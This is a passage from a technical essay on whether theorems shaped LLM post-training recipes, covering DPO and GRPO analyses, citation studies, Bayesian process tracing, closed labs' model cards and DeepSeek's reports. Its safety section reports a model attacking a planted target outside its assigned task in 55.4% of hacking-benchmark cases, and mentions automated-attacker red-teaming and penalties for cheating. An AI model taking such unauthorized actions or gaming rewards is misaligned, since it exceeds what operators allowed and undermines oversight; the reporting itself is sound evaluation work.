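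| Weak penalty under near-certain preferences | Limit what one pair can gain | Squared loss with target $1/(2\beta)$ | Unlikely |
| | | Early stopping, several labels per pair | Yes |
| Choices that no score fits (2026) | Don't expect a larger model to remove the error | All three comparisons collected for triples of answers | Unlikely |
| | | A judge that compares two answers directly | Yes |
| Coverage | Train on fresh answers or widen the data | Online sampling, stored answers from many models | Yes |
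| | Control the KL distance on fresh answers | Unlabelled fresh answers in a DPO stage | Unlikely |
| Chi-squared regularization | Penalize the probability ratio itself | $z + \log z$ in place of $\log z$, with clipping | Unlikely |
| | | Larger $\beta$ | Yes |
| Likelihood displacement | Watch the preferred answer's own probability | Supervised term on the preferred answer | Yes |
| | Avoid pairs that look alike inside the model | Filter based on internal states | Unlikely |
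| Shared internal shift (2026) | Don't rely on ranking accuracy alone | Shared shift subtracted when computing the loss | Unlikely |
| Judging easier than writing | Train online where checking is easy | Online training for checkable tasks, DPO elsewhere | Yes |
| GRPO biases | Remove both divisions | Constant in place of answer length, and no standard deviation | Unlikely for both together; yes for length alone |

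## What would show that a theorem shaped a recipe

A lab that trains on fresh answers is doing what the coverage theorem recommends, but that alone does not show that the theorem shaped its recipe. That conclusion combines four claims that need very different amounts of evidence.

### Four claims

The weakest claim is that the recipe is compatible with the theorem, since almost any recipe is. Song and colleagues proved that DPO can fail badly when the stored answers it trains on have gaps, but a team can still use DPO and hope its own data have none. A DPO recipe is therefore as compatible with the theorem as an online one.

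A somewhat stronger claim is that the recipe uses a method the theorem concerns. Anyone can check this if the recipe is public, but it doesn't establish whether the theorem or the recipe came first. For example, Liu and colleagues found two biases in GRPO's update rule that affect every model trained with the original algorithm. Those models include R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had finished before the analysis existed.

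The makers may also have known the theorem and cited it. Citations are the most visible sign of influence, but the best data suggest that many cited works had little of it. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked researchers who had published papers in 2015 about two of the references in each paper. The 9,380 respondents rated 17,154 references and gave 54% of them one of the two lowest ratings for influence on their research choices. The lowest rating meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference. The researchers found about 42% of the references only after the early stage of the project, some of them during peer review.

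Highly cited references were more likely to have influenced a core part of the paper citing them, such as the choice of method. The chance was 6.2% for a reference with a single citation and 20.6% for one with 10,000. A citation of the DPO paper is therefore better evidence of influence than a citation of a little-known theorem, though by this measure it would still usually not mark a major influence. The percentages don't carry over directly to companies' technical reports, because the survey covered academic papers and companies may have other reasons to cite. The ratings also depend on the researchers' memory and honesty. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) defines an influential reference as one that the citing authors call influential, and concedes that they can credit a reference that had little influence or overlook one that had a lot.

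Only the remaining claim is about influence. It is the claim that without the theorem, the recipe would have been different or the team would have arrived at it later. This is a strict standard. A team might switch to online training because it read a theorem and believed it, even though its own experiments would soon have forced the switch anyway. Everyone involved could honestly say that the theorem had persuaded them, but its only effect would have been to bring the switch forward by a few weeks.

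In *Verbal Behavior*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner set a similar standard for literary borrowing. Besides finding a similar passage in a work that the author could have read, one must show that the author's behaviour "is not probable for other reasons".

### Other ways to reach the same recipe

For post-training, the most obvious other reason is trial and error. In *A recipe for frontier model post-training* (2024), from the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert described the choice of algorithm at large labs as "mostly a simplicity-based decision". The article quotes a member of the Llama 3 team, who said that their simple DPO-based loop "performed best empirically". The loop also let people work on coding and mathematics separately and feed their data into it, and no theorem about DPO covers how easily a large team can divide up its work.

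Online data has a practical origin too. In a podcast interview from around 2022 (a transcript is on Hugging Face), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the PPO paper, described fixing over-optimization by collecting fresh comparisons of the model's new answers, refitting the reward model and training again. This addresses much the same problem as the coverage theorem, but he presented it as routine maintenance, about two years before Song and colleagues published their proof.

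Labs also copy each other, which can spread a choice that nobody has tested properly. Finbarr Timbers, who worked on post-training at the nonprofit institute Ai2, gave an example in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Most developers had dropped the traditional RLHF stage by 2026, but Nvidia kept one for its Nemotron 3 Super model and saw large gains. Timbers suspected that some recipe changes follow "what's in fashion" more than rigorous ablations.

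In other cases the practice comes first and theory explains it afterwards. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, studied reference resets, in which developers periodically replace the frozen reference model with the latest version of the model in training. They proved that with a fixed reference, a basic form of reinforcement learning can make the best answer extremely rare while the average reward rises. In their worst-case example, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, and training makes it exponentially rarer before any recovery. Resets prevent this, at least in the simplified models for which the paper gives full guarantees.

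The paper names DeepSeek's models and a method called ProRL as existing examples of resets, and its guarantees also cover algorithms like those behind the Kimi models. These recipes fit the theorem very well, but the theorem didn't shape them, because they existed before the paper appeared in November 2026. A reader who came across the theorem first could easily assume the recipes came later.

Theory and practice may also have drawn on the same earlier idea. Learning from one's own actions is basic to reinforcement learning and much older than language models. It gave labs a reason to try online training and theorists a reason to analyse it, so both could have done so without influencing each other.

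Even a well-documented case doesn't exclude all of these explanations. In 2025 Scott Geng and colleagues proposed the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that preference training depends more on the gap in quality between two answers than on how good the better one is. Geng and Lambert (2026) summarize the main experiment in *Research in the Wild*. An 8-billion-parameter model that scored 76.0% on grade-school maths fell to 70.3% after imitating a 3-billion-parameter model, and to 46.4% after imitating a 1-billion-parameter one. When the researchers instead used DPO to train it to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to the 1-billion-parameter model's, its score rose to 81.5%.

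Ai2 then used the idea in its open model Olmo 3. The team included weak models among those writing answers, used the worst answer as the rejected one, and added pairs in which model size alone decided which answer counted as better. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes the team's DPO approach as "an expansion of" the delta learning paper. The evidence therefore includes a named source that came before the model, a specific change to the data, and testimony from one of the model's makers.

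But Geng and Lambert note that the developers of another open model, SmolLM3, "converged to a similar preference data setup". Ai2 might therefore have found its method without the paper, though probably later, and speeding up the discovery would still count as influence. Delta learning also entered the recipe as a hypothesis supported by experiments, so the case better illustrates how to trace research in general than how to trace a theorem.

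### Influence that leaves no citation

The opposite error is to miss a theorem's influence because the report doesn't cite it. Suppose a team has twenty ideas and enough computing power to test five. A researcher who knows the coverage theorem argues for testing online data first, the test succeeds, and the technical report describes the test. Without the theorem, the team might have run that experiment six months later, so the theorem influenced the recipe, but the report reads like trial and error. When a team uses a theorem to rule out an experiment, there is even less evidence of the theorem's influence.

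Theory also reaches people through teaching and conversation. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that researchers more often discovered references through colleagues, talks and classes early in a project, when the main choices were still open, than later. Someone who follows the decision guide by Raheja and Pochhi could act on several theorems without having read any of them.

Analogies can work in a similar way. Timbers compared delta learning to a technique from image generators, in which the difference between a later and an earlier version of a model steers the output. A researcher who borrows an idea this way may never write down a derivation and may not remember where the idea came from.

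These routes make theory's influence harder to rule out, but also too easy to assert. Nearly everyone who designs post-training has learned some reinforcement-learning theory, and in that sense theory has influenced every recipe. A claim of influence can be tested only if it specifies a theorem, the choice it supposedly changed, and what the team would otherwise have done.

### A worked example

Social scientists who study the causes of single events approach this kind of problem with a method called process tracing. It sorts evidence by what passing or failing a test would establish. According to Andrew Bennett's summary in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), an explanation has to pass a "hoop test" to remain a serious candidate, while a "straw in the wind" is only suggestive. Passing a "smoking gun" test strongly supports an explanation, but according to a BetterEvaluation guide,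 failing one only weakens it.

Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, defend a version of the method based on probabilities. Let $p$ be the chance of influence before seeing a piece of evidence, $a$ the chance of seeing that evidence if there was influence, and $b$ the chance of seeing it if there was none. The chance of influence after seeing it is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

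These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If we start from a 10% chance that a coverage theorem led a lab toward online data, then in 1,000 imaginary labs, the theorem influenced 100 and did not influence the other 900.

Suppose a lab turns out to use online data. If 95% of the 100 influenced labs and 80% of the 900 others use it, that is 95 influenced labs and 720 others. The chance that this lab was influenced is then 95 in 815, or about 12%. That is barely higher than the original 10%, because online data is common even among labs that weren't influenced.

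Now suppose we know only that the lab has said nothing about its reasons. If 97% of labs influenced by the theorem and 99% of other labs would stay silent, the chance of influence remains about 10%, so a closed lab's silence is almost no evidence either way.

A citation of the theorem beside an ablation designed to test it is stronger evidence. If 30% of influenced labs would publish this and only 1% of the others would, then 30 influenced labs and 9 others would do so, and the chance of influence rises to about 77%. These figures assume more open labs than the figures for silence do, because a lab with a 97% chance of saying nothing can't have a 30% chance of publishing both. The result depends only on the ratio of the two chances, so 3% against 0.1% would also give 77%.

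The table shows how the answers change with the starting estimate. Each row starts afresh.

| Evidence | Chance if influenced | Chance if not | Result from 1% | Result from 10% | Result from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses online data | 95% | 80% | 1.2% | 12% | 34% |
| Does not use online data | 5% | 20% | 0.3% | 3% | 10% |
| Silence | 97% | 99% | 1.0% | 10% | 30% |
| Citation beside an ablation | 30% | 1% | 23% | 77% | 93% |

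Online data is roughly a hoop test, since its absence would cut the estimate from 10% to 3% but its presence would add little. Finding the citation and ablation would be close to a smoking gun, but not finding them in an open lab's report would lower the estimate only from 10% to about 7%.

The least reliable estimate is the 1%, the share of uninfluenced labs that would publish the same thing because they ran the ablation for their own reasons and found the theorem while writing up. The true share may be higher, given how many references the researchers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' survey discovered late. If it is 10%, the 77% drops to 25%. Dated notes showing that the team discussed the theorem before planning the experiment would rule out most cases of late discovery.

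A method is better evidence of a theorem's influence while it is still unusual. If only 20% of uninfluenced labs used online data, finding that a lab used it would raise the estimate to 35%. Silence would be stronger evidence against influence if it came from a lab that normally explains its choices. If such a lab stayed silent about a theorem 30% of the time when the theorem had influenced it and 95% of the time when it had not, its silence would lower an estimate of 10% to about 3%.

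Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. A lab that publishes a successful ablation of online data will almost certainly use online data, whatever prompted the ablation. Treating the ablation and the later use as independent evidence that a theorem shaped the recipe would therefore lead to too much confidence.

### Three positions

People in the field give very different estimates of theory's influence on practice. In the 2026 paper on reference resets, Huang and colleagues write that theory has "provided key design principles for policy optimization methods". Their examples are PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which they trace to theoretical work from 2001 and 2002. Sham Kakade, a co-author of the paper, also wrote that early work and so has a stake in the claim, but the published record supports much of it.

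Kakade and Langford had proved a lower bound on how much a policy improves in one update, but only for new policies that are a mixture of the old policy and another one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), extended the bound to all policies that choose their actions with some randomness:

$$\eta(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) \ \ge\ L(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) - C\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}, \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

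Here $\eta$ is the true expected reward, and $L$ is an approximation of it that uses the situations the old policy encounters. $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ is the largest distance between the old and new policies across all situations, $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. An update that raises the right-hand side above the old policy's reward is certain to improve the policy.

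Schulman and colleagues then departed from the theorem to get a usable algorithm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty $C$ is 39,600 times $\epsilon$, and they acknowledged that the theoretical penalty would make the steps "very small", so they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL distance. Limiting the distance in every situation was impractical, so they limited the average, which worked about as well in their experiments. PPO later replaced this limit with a simpler one, and OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT.

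This is a very clear path from a theorem to a recipe, but it supports only a limited claim. Theory supplied the principle of improving the policy in small, controlled steps, and experiments determined the step size. Schulman and colleagues cite earlier work that had proposed similar updates, so something like TRPO might have appeared without the bound. Huang and colleagues don't extend their claim to the present. They write that most existing guarantees offer "little guidance" for post-training because those guarantees ignore the quality of the base model.

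Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, take the opposite view of practice today. They write that developers still train neural networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error" and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They are theorists who believe a useful theory is emerging, so they have no obvious reason to play down its importance. But their statement covers deep learning as a whole, and they list exceptions, such as rules for transferring training settings from small models to large ones. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) offers one reason for the gap, which is that theoretical work often relies on simplified models that "depart from frontier systems".

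Recent recipes give this view some support. Huang and colleagues observe that developers of the leading open models agree little even on which objective to optimize. Timbers noted that the reports on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 give opposite advice about temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's sampled answers are. One recommends starting high and going low, and the other the reverse. Both may be right for their own models, but opposite schedules would be surprising if both teams had derived them from the same theory.

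The third position is that outsiders can't tell. In the same conversation, Timbers suggested that the largest labs may not need delta learning, which might explain why it gets few citations. Lambert answered, "Or they don't tell us." He made the remark in passing, but it points to a gap in the evidence. Citations would be just as scarce whether the labs had never tried the method, had tried and rejected it, or used it every day.

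These positions conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues are talking about where the basic algorithms came from, Simon and colleagues about how people train models now, and Lambert about what the public can know. They do lead to different expectations about a lab's internal records. If theory guides practice, the records should contain derivations or discussions of theorems that predate the experiments they concern, and design choices that are hard to explain without the theory. If theory follows practice, the records should mostly contain long series of experiments, with theorems appearing after the decisions or only in drafts of the technical report. Lambert's remark is compatible with either, but it implies that the published reports would look much the same in both cases.

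## What closed labs publish about their training

The best-known refusal to publish training details is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A year earlier, OpenAI had published the numbers of contractors, prompts and rankings behind InstructGPT. For GPT-4, it wrote that it had fine-tuned the model with RLHF and cited one source for the method. It gave no further details about "dataset construction, training method, or similar", and none about the model's size or training compute. Its stated reasons were "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models".

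OpenAI was more open about pretraining. It predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also published the form of the curve it fitted:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is the compute, and OpenAI estimated the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the smaller models. It published some results of post-training but no comparable analysis. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average, so OpenAI concluded that exam skill came mostly from pretraining. Human labellers preferred GPT-4's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts.

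The exam comparison is a crude ablation, since it removes all of post-training at once. The labellers' comparison doesn't isolate post-training, because the two models differ in other ways too. Neither result shows whether PPO beat some alternative, or whether anyone at OpenAI tried one. But the report came out in March 2023, before DPO and the results that build on it, so those papers can't have shaped GPT-4 as OpenAI first released it.

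### Cards for recent models

The main public document about a new closed model is now usually the system card or model card that its developer publishes at release. System cards deal mostly with risk. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one heading on data and training and more than a dozen on dangerous capabilities, threat models and safeguards.

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is three short paragraphs long. Its main statement about post-training is that OpenAI's reasoning models "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning". According to the rest of that paragraph, this teaches the models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. In a later section on alignment, OpenAI adds that it teaches the model its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should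 behave, through a large and varied set of examples. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm or the source of the rewards in either section. It also doesn't mention a penalty for drifting from a reference model, report an ablation, cite any theory or discuss online and offline data. Reinforcement learning normally involves fresh answers, but online training is so common that its use would be at most very weak evidence that the coverage theorem had any influence.

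The paragraph on reinforcement learning is also older than the model, since OpenAI used the same sentences in its card for GPT-5.2. They may well be true of both models, but readers can't tell from them whether the recipe changed in between. The description of the data has become shorter. The GPT-5.6 card listed public internet data, data obtained through partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers. The GPT-6 Astra card mentions only "diverse datasets" and some filtering.

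The training section of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 begins with the data, which Anthropic calls "a proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training methods as undisclosed.

Google is slightly more specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from late 2025, has one sentence on post-training data, which lists data for instruction tuning (another name for supervised fine-tuning), data for reinforcement learning and "human-preference data". So preferences had some part in post-training, but they could have gone into a reward model, a DPO stage or both. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier card for information on the training data.

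### How many recipes would fit

A rough count shows how little these statements narrow down how a model was trained. The table lists five choices a developer must make, with a few known options for each.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning algorithm | PPO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO |
| Scores for tasks no program can check | Reward model fitted to preferences, or a model grading against written criteria |
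| Separate stage on stored preference pairs | None, DPO, IPO, χPO |
| Penalty for drifting during reinforcement learning | None, KL, chi-squared |
| Final model | Trained directly, or distilled from specialists |

These options combine into $3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 144$ recipes. OpenAI's 2026 sentence about GPT-6 Astra fits all of them. Google's mention of human preferences excludes the 18 that use written criteria and have no preference stage, which leaves 126. The GPT-4 report, though famous for withholding details, was more specific about post-training than either because it named RLHF. In the strict sense, RLHF requires a reward model fitted to preferences, so a similar statement about a model today would leave 72 recipes.

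Of the 144 recipes, 112 contain at least one of the four options that a team would be unlikely to find by trial and error: Dr. GRPO, IPO, χPO or the chi-squared penalty. These counts aren't probabilities, since some combinations are far more popular than others, and a longer list of options would change them. But the Astra card gives no evidence about whether OpenAI uses any of those four methods.

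The sentence rules out some recipes, such as supervised fine-tuning alone and Meta's recipe for Llama 3, which used no online reinforcement learning. That would have been informative in 2022. By late 2026, nearly every leading recipe includes reinforcement learning, so the sentence rules out very little that anyone would have guessed.

### What the Transparency Index measures

AI companies' secrecy extends beyond training, and a group of university researchers has tracked it since 2023. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and scored 13 of them on a 100-point scale. Each indicator used in the scoring has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers collected the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic,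 DeepSeek and xAI.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score ever, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Changes to the index may explain part of the fall, since the researchers replaced many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The new companies can't explain all of it, because most of the companies scored in both years also went down. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs, which still scored well, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

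The index is a poor guide to theory's influence, though. Of its 34 indicators on how companies build their models, 12 concern how companies acquire data, three how they process it, five the properties of the data, and nine computing and its environmental effects. The remaining five cover everything else, including training methods, and a company could earn all five points without explaining why it chose one loss function over another.

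Wan and colleagues group DeepSeek with Meta and Alibaba as influential but relatively opaque open developers, and the three average 30 on the index. Yet DeepSeek published the formula for GRPO and described R1's training in enough detail to give the number of steps with a preference reward. It scored low because the index also covers many other things, such as where the data came from and how people use the model. Someone looking for a theorem's influence would learn far more from DeepSeek's papers than from OpenAI's cards, although both companies are in the middle group of the index.

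### Safety experiments without the recipe

Closed labs reveal more about training when the subject is safety. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI declined to describe the training method but did describe one source of reward in some detail. During RLHF, classifiers built from GPT-4 itself used a human-written rubric to give the model an extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

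In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI writes that it trained the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to make the model follow malicious instructions. OpenAI also reports changing "our grading during reinforcement learning" to improve alignment, but doesn't describe the changes.

Labs may publish some training details because readers need them to interpret test results. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second target outside the assigned task, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. A reader can't interpret this result without knowing whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar traps. In an update six days after release, OpenAI clarified that it had built no training environments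 specifically for this test, but that its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions on other tasks.

The card mentions the reward penalty for cheating because the test result would mean little without it. It doesn't explain how OpenAI detects cheating, how large the penalty is or what happened in runs without the penalty. An outsider would need these details to connect the penalty with any theory of reward hacking.

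Anthropic has gone further and published controlled experiments. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues used older Claude models to test whether alignment training carries over to situations very different from those in training. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

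These ablations from Anthropic, a closed lab, give a reason for preferring one kind of training data to another. They are good evidence that Anthropic's researchers choose such data by comparing the options and checking whether the gain extends beyond the test. They are much weaker evidence about how any current Claude model was trained, because Anthropic ran them on older models. They also compare training data, whereas most preference theory is about losses and coverage.

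Labs choose which experiments to publish, and safety is a large part of that choice, so the published experiments may not be representative. Finding few theorems cited in published safety research would not show that theory plays a small part in the experiments that stay private. A count of citations could also overstate theory's influence, since researchers writing for an academic audience may cite more theory than the engineers who run the main training do.

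### Reasons for secrecy

Competition is the more convincing of OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy. Experiments at this scale are expensive, and a rival that learns which one of twenty ideas worked can skip testing the other nineteen. This applies even to published ideas. Anyone can read the χPO paper, but competitors would still gain a good deal from learning that χPO had improved a lab's best model.

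The argument from safety is less clear, because OpenAI didn't spell it out in 2023. Presumably the concern is that a full recipe would help others build powerful models with fewer precautions. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, makes a related argument, treating the unauthorized training of models on another company's outputs as a safety risk. OpenAI particularly emphasizes protecting the exact text of its models' reasoning, for cybersecurity reasons. A rival could train directly on that text. The name of a loss function or a sentence about why a team chose it is far less useful to an attacker, so the safety argument for withholding those details is weaker.

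OpenAI acknowledged "the scientific value of further transparency" and planned to share more technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing that value against competition and safety. Other researchers would still be unable to check OpenAI's work under this arrangement.

Wan and colleagues reply that transparency is an essential public good. Because companies in the same industry score so differently, they also argue that a company's score mostly reflects how much priority it gives to openness. Companies that sell mainly to businesses score well above the rest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, score in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these five want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one, and don't expect market forces to change this for the most opaque topics.

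DeepSeek has published its algorithms and the outline of its training, and it still competes with the leading labs. That makes it a better answer to OpenAI's case for secrecy than IBM's score of 95, because OpenAI arguably has more to lose than IBM by publishing a recipe that rivals are eager to copy. DeepSeek's example doesn't prove that OpenAI could publish as much without harm to itself, since a company that is catching up may gain more from attention than it loses to imitators.

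### What the law makes labs write down

The European Union's AI Act requires the kind of record that would help most in judging theory's influence on practice. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date, with an exception for some open models. Annex XI requires this documentation to include the training methods and techniques, what the model is designed to optimize for, and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". For models that pose systemic risks, a category meant for the most capable models, developers must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable.

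The Act gives the public no right to this documentation. The developer has to provide it on request to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of documents, listed in Annex XII, which does not include the rationale for training choices.

The public gets a summary of the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of data, and OpenAI states that the disclosures also apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. Such a summary could show that a company uses synthetic data, for example, but because it is about content, it would not explain why the company chose one training objective over another.

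California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It covers safety frameworks, risk assessments and incidents, but does not require developers to publish how they train their models.

Even an official with full access to the Annex XI documentation might not be able to tell whether a theorem had influenced the training. A developer could well satisfy the requirement for a rationale by writing "We trained on fresh answers because this gave the best results in our tests." Annex XI does not require the developer to cite research, date its decisions or list the options it rejected. The developer may also write the explanation long after making the choice, and it has some reason to make the choice look more principled to a regulator than it was. A cited theorem would therefore be weak evidence of influence without dated notes to support it.

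## Recipes that are described but not released

Some developers release a model's weights and a long report on its training, but not the data or the training code. These reports contain much of what the closed labs' cards leave out, including loss functions, settings and sometimes the reasons for a choice. A reader can therefore search them for signs that particular theorems influenced the training. DeepSeek's reports are the most useful for this because they document one algorithm across several models.

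### GRPO and R1

When Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in February 2024, they gave practical reasons for dropping PPO's value model, which takes a lot of memory and compute and is hard to train. They added that a group average suits reward models, which also learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Liu and colleagues published their analysis of GRPO's biases a year later, so it could not have influenced the original design.

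R1 went through four stages after pretraining, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mixture that included filtered answers from the model itself, and ran reinforcement learning a second time. The reasons DeepSeek gives for its choices are mostly hunches and observations. It skipped fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It rewarded R1 for keeping to one language because people found the result easier to read, even though its own ablation showed a slight loss in performance.

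A developer's stated reasons can settle whether an ambiguous practice reflects a theory's influence. To build the preference data for R1's helpfulness score, DeepSeek had its V3 model judge each pair of answers four times, with the stated purpose of cancelling out the judge's bias toward whichever answer came first. Without that explanation, the repeated judging could look like an application of the IPO analysis of near-certain preferences, which implies that collecting several labels per pair is useful. DeepSeek then discarded the pairs with close scores, which goes against the advice from that analysis because it makes the remaining preferences look more certain.

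The settings also show how loosely a recipe can follow the theory behind it. PPO's limit on step size comes from the TRPO bound and is usually set to 0.2. DeepSeek set it to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so raising the probability of a token that starts at 5% can keep bringing gains until it reaches 55%. DeepSeek explains that a low limit cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

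Even a published formula may not show exactly what was run. Shao and colleagues wrote GRPO with a separate probability ratio for each token and a division by the answer's length. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same algorithm with one ratio for the whole answer and no division by length. Read literally, this version lacks the length bias that Liu and colleagues found. But DeepSeek's remark about cutting off the gradient for many tokens suggests that the limit on the ratio was applied to each token separately, so the printed formula is probably shorthand. The training code could confirm this, but the released weights can't.

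The first version of the R1 report, from January 2025, also had a short section on two approaches that failed. One used a learned model to score each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through possible solutions the way game-playing programs search through moves. DeepSeek explained what went wrong but gave no figures, so readers can't tell how hard the team tried.

*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, along with the referees' comments and DeepSeek's replies. The revision is much more exact, giving the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty (0.001), the number of answers per question (16) and how often the team replaced the reference model (every 400 steps). Peer review lets referees ask why a team made a choice and puts the answer on record, an opportunity most readers of a company report don't have. But DeepSeek wrote these replies after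 R1's release, when it already knew what had worked.

### V3.2 and the KL penalty

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) lists several corrections to GRPO. The correction to the KL penalty is the clearest sign of mathematical reasoning in the series.

GRPO estimates the KL distance from the tokens that the model happens to generate. With $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for a generated token, Shao and colleagues used

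$$k = \rho - \log\rho - 1$$

They called this estimator unbiased and cited a 2020 blog post by John Schulman. Averaged over tokens from the current model, $k$ does equal the KL distance. Training doesn't use the value of $k$, though. It uses the gradient, which is

$$\nabla k = (1-\rho)\,\nabla\log\pi$$

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 0.01%. Then $\rho$ is 1,000, and the old penalty pushes the token's log-probability back up with a weight of 999. The gradient of the real KL distance would use a weight of $\log\rho$, about 6.9. Averaged over the current model's tokens, the old penalty's gradient is the gradient of the KL distance with the two models swapped.

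DeepSeek's correction multiplies $k$ by $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ to account for the answers having come from a slightly older model, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. This factor also depends on the current model, $\pi$, so it contributes to the gradient. When the two models coincide, the weight becomes exactly $\log\rho$.

The error stayed in DeepSeek's published formulas for 22 months, and R1 succeeded despite it. One likely reason is that R1 gave the penalty a small weight. At R1's setting of 0.001, the 999 in the example shrinks to about 1, the size of an ordinary advantage, whereas it would be about 40 at the 0.04 that Shao and colleagues used. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better on mathematics, and in that case the correction hardly matters.

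Nobody would find this exact factor by adjusting settings, so someone must have derived it, but a published theorem need not have influenced DeepSeek. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites two 2025 papers on KL estimation in reinforcement learning. *A comedy of estimators* came out in December, too late to have shaped V3.2, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* came out earlier that year, so DeepSeek could have used it. DeepSeek's report cites neither and credits only Schulman's blog post. A capable engineer who asked why training had become unstable could also have worked out the correction in an afternoon.

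V3.2 has another possible trace of theory's influence, which DeepSeek doesn't comment on. V3.2 now computes the advantage as an answer's score minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues recommended this change in their Dr. GRPO paper, which DeepSeek doesn't cite. They also recommended removing the division by the answer's length, but V3.2's formula keeps it. DeepSeek may have tested both changes and kept the one that helped, or dropped the standard deviation for reasons of its own. An ablation might have distinguished these explanations, but DeepSeek published none for any of its corrections to GRPO.

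### Mismatched models, and what DeepSeek withholds

The remaining corrections in V3.2 deal with differences between the model that generates the answers and the model being trained on them. DeepSeek generates a large batch of answers, then updates the model several times, using part of the batch each time. For R1-Zero, the batch had 8,192 answers split into 16 parts, so by the last part the model had been updated 15 times since it generated the answers. The software that generates answers also computes probabilities slightly differently from the software used for training.

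V3.2 has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A small numerical difference can send the same token to different experts during generation and training, so DeepSeek records which experts handled each token during generation and forces the same choice in training. It calls this step "crucial" for stability and has used it since DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025. For another correction, DeepSeek does use textbook theory to explain what was wrong. Generation normally excludes very unlikely tokens, and training that doesn't exclude the same ones "violates the principles of importance sampling", the technique of reweighting samples from one distribution to represent another. DeepSeek also drops wrong answers that the current model has become much less likely to write. It justifies this with an intuition and the observation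 that it helped in some unstable runs.

Even so, nobody could repeat the training from the report. DeepSeek gives the form of these corrections but no values for the step limit, the KL weight or the threshold for dropping answers. It reports using 50,275 search tasks and 24,667 programming tasks but does not release them. For general questions, a model grades each answer against criteria written for that question, which are also unreleased. In the published ablations, which concern synthetic tasks for AI agents, training on those tasks alone improved scores on three tool-use benchmarks.

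The omission of failed experiments matters most for judging theory's influence on practice. If DeepSeek had tried IPO or χPO and found no benefit, its report would look the same as if nobody there had heard of them.
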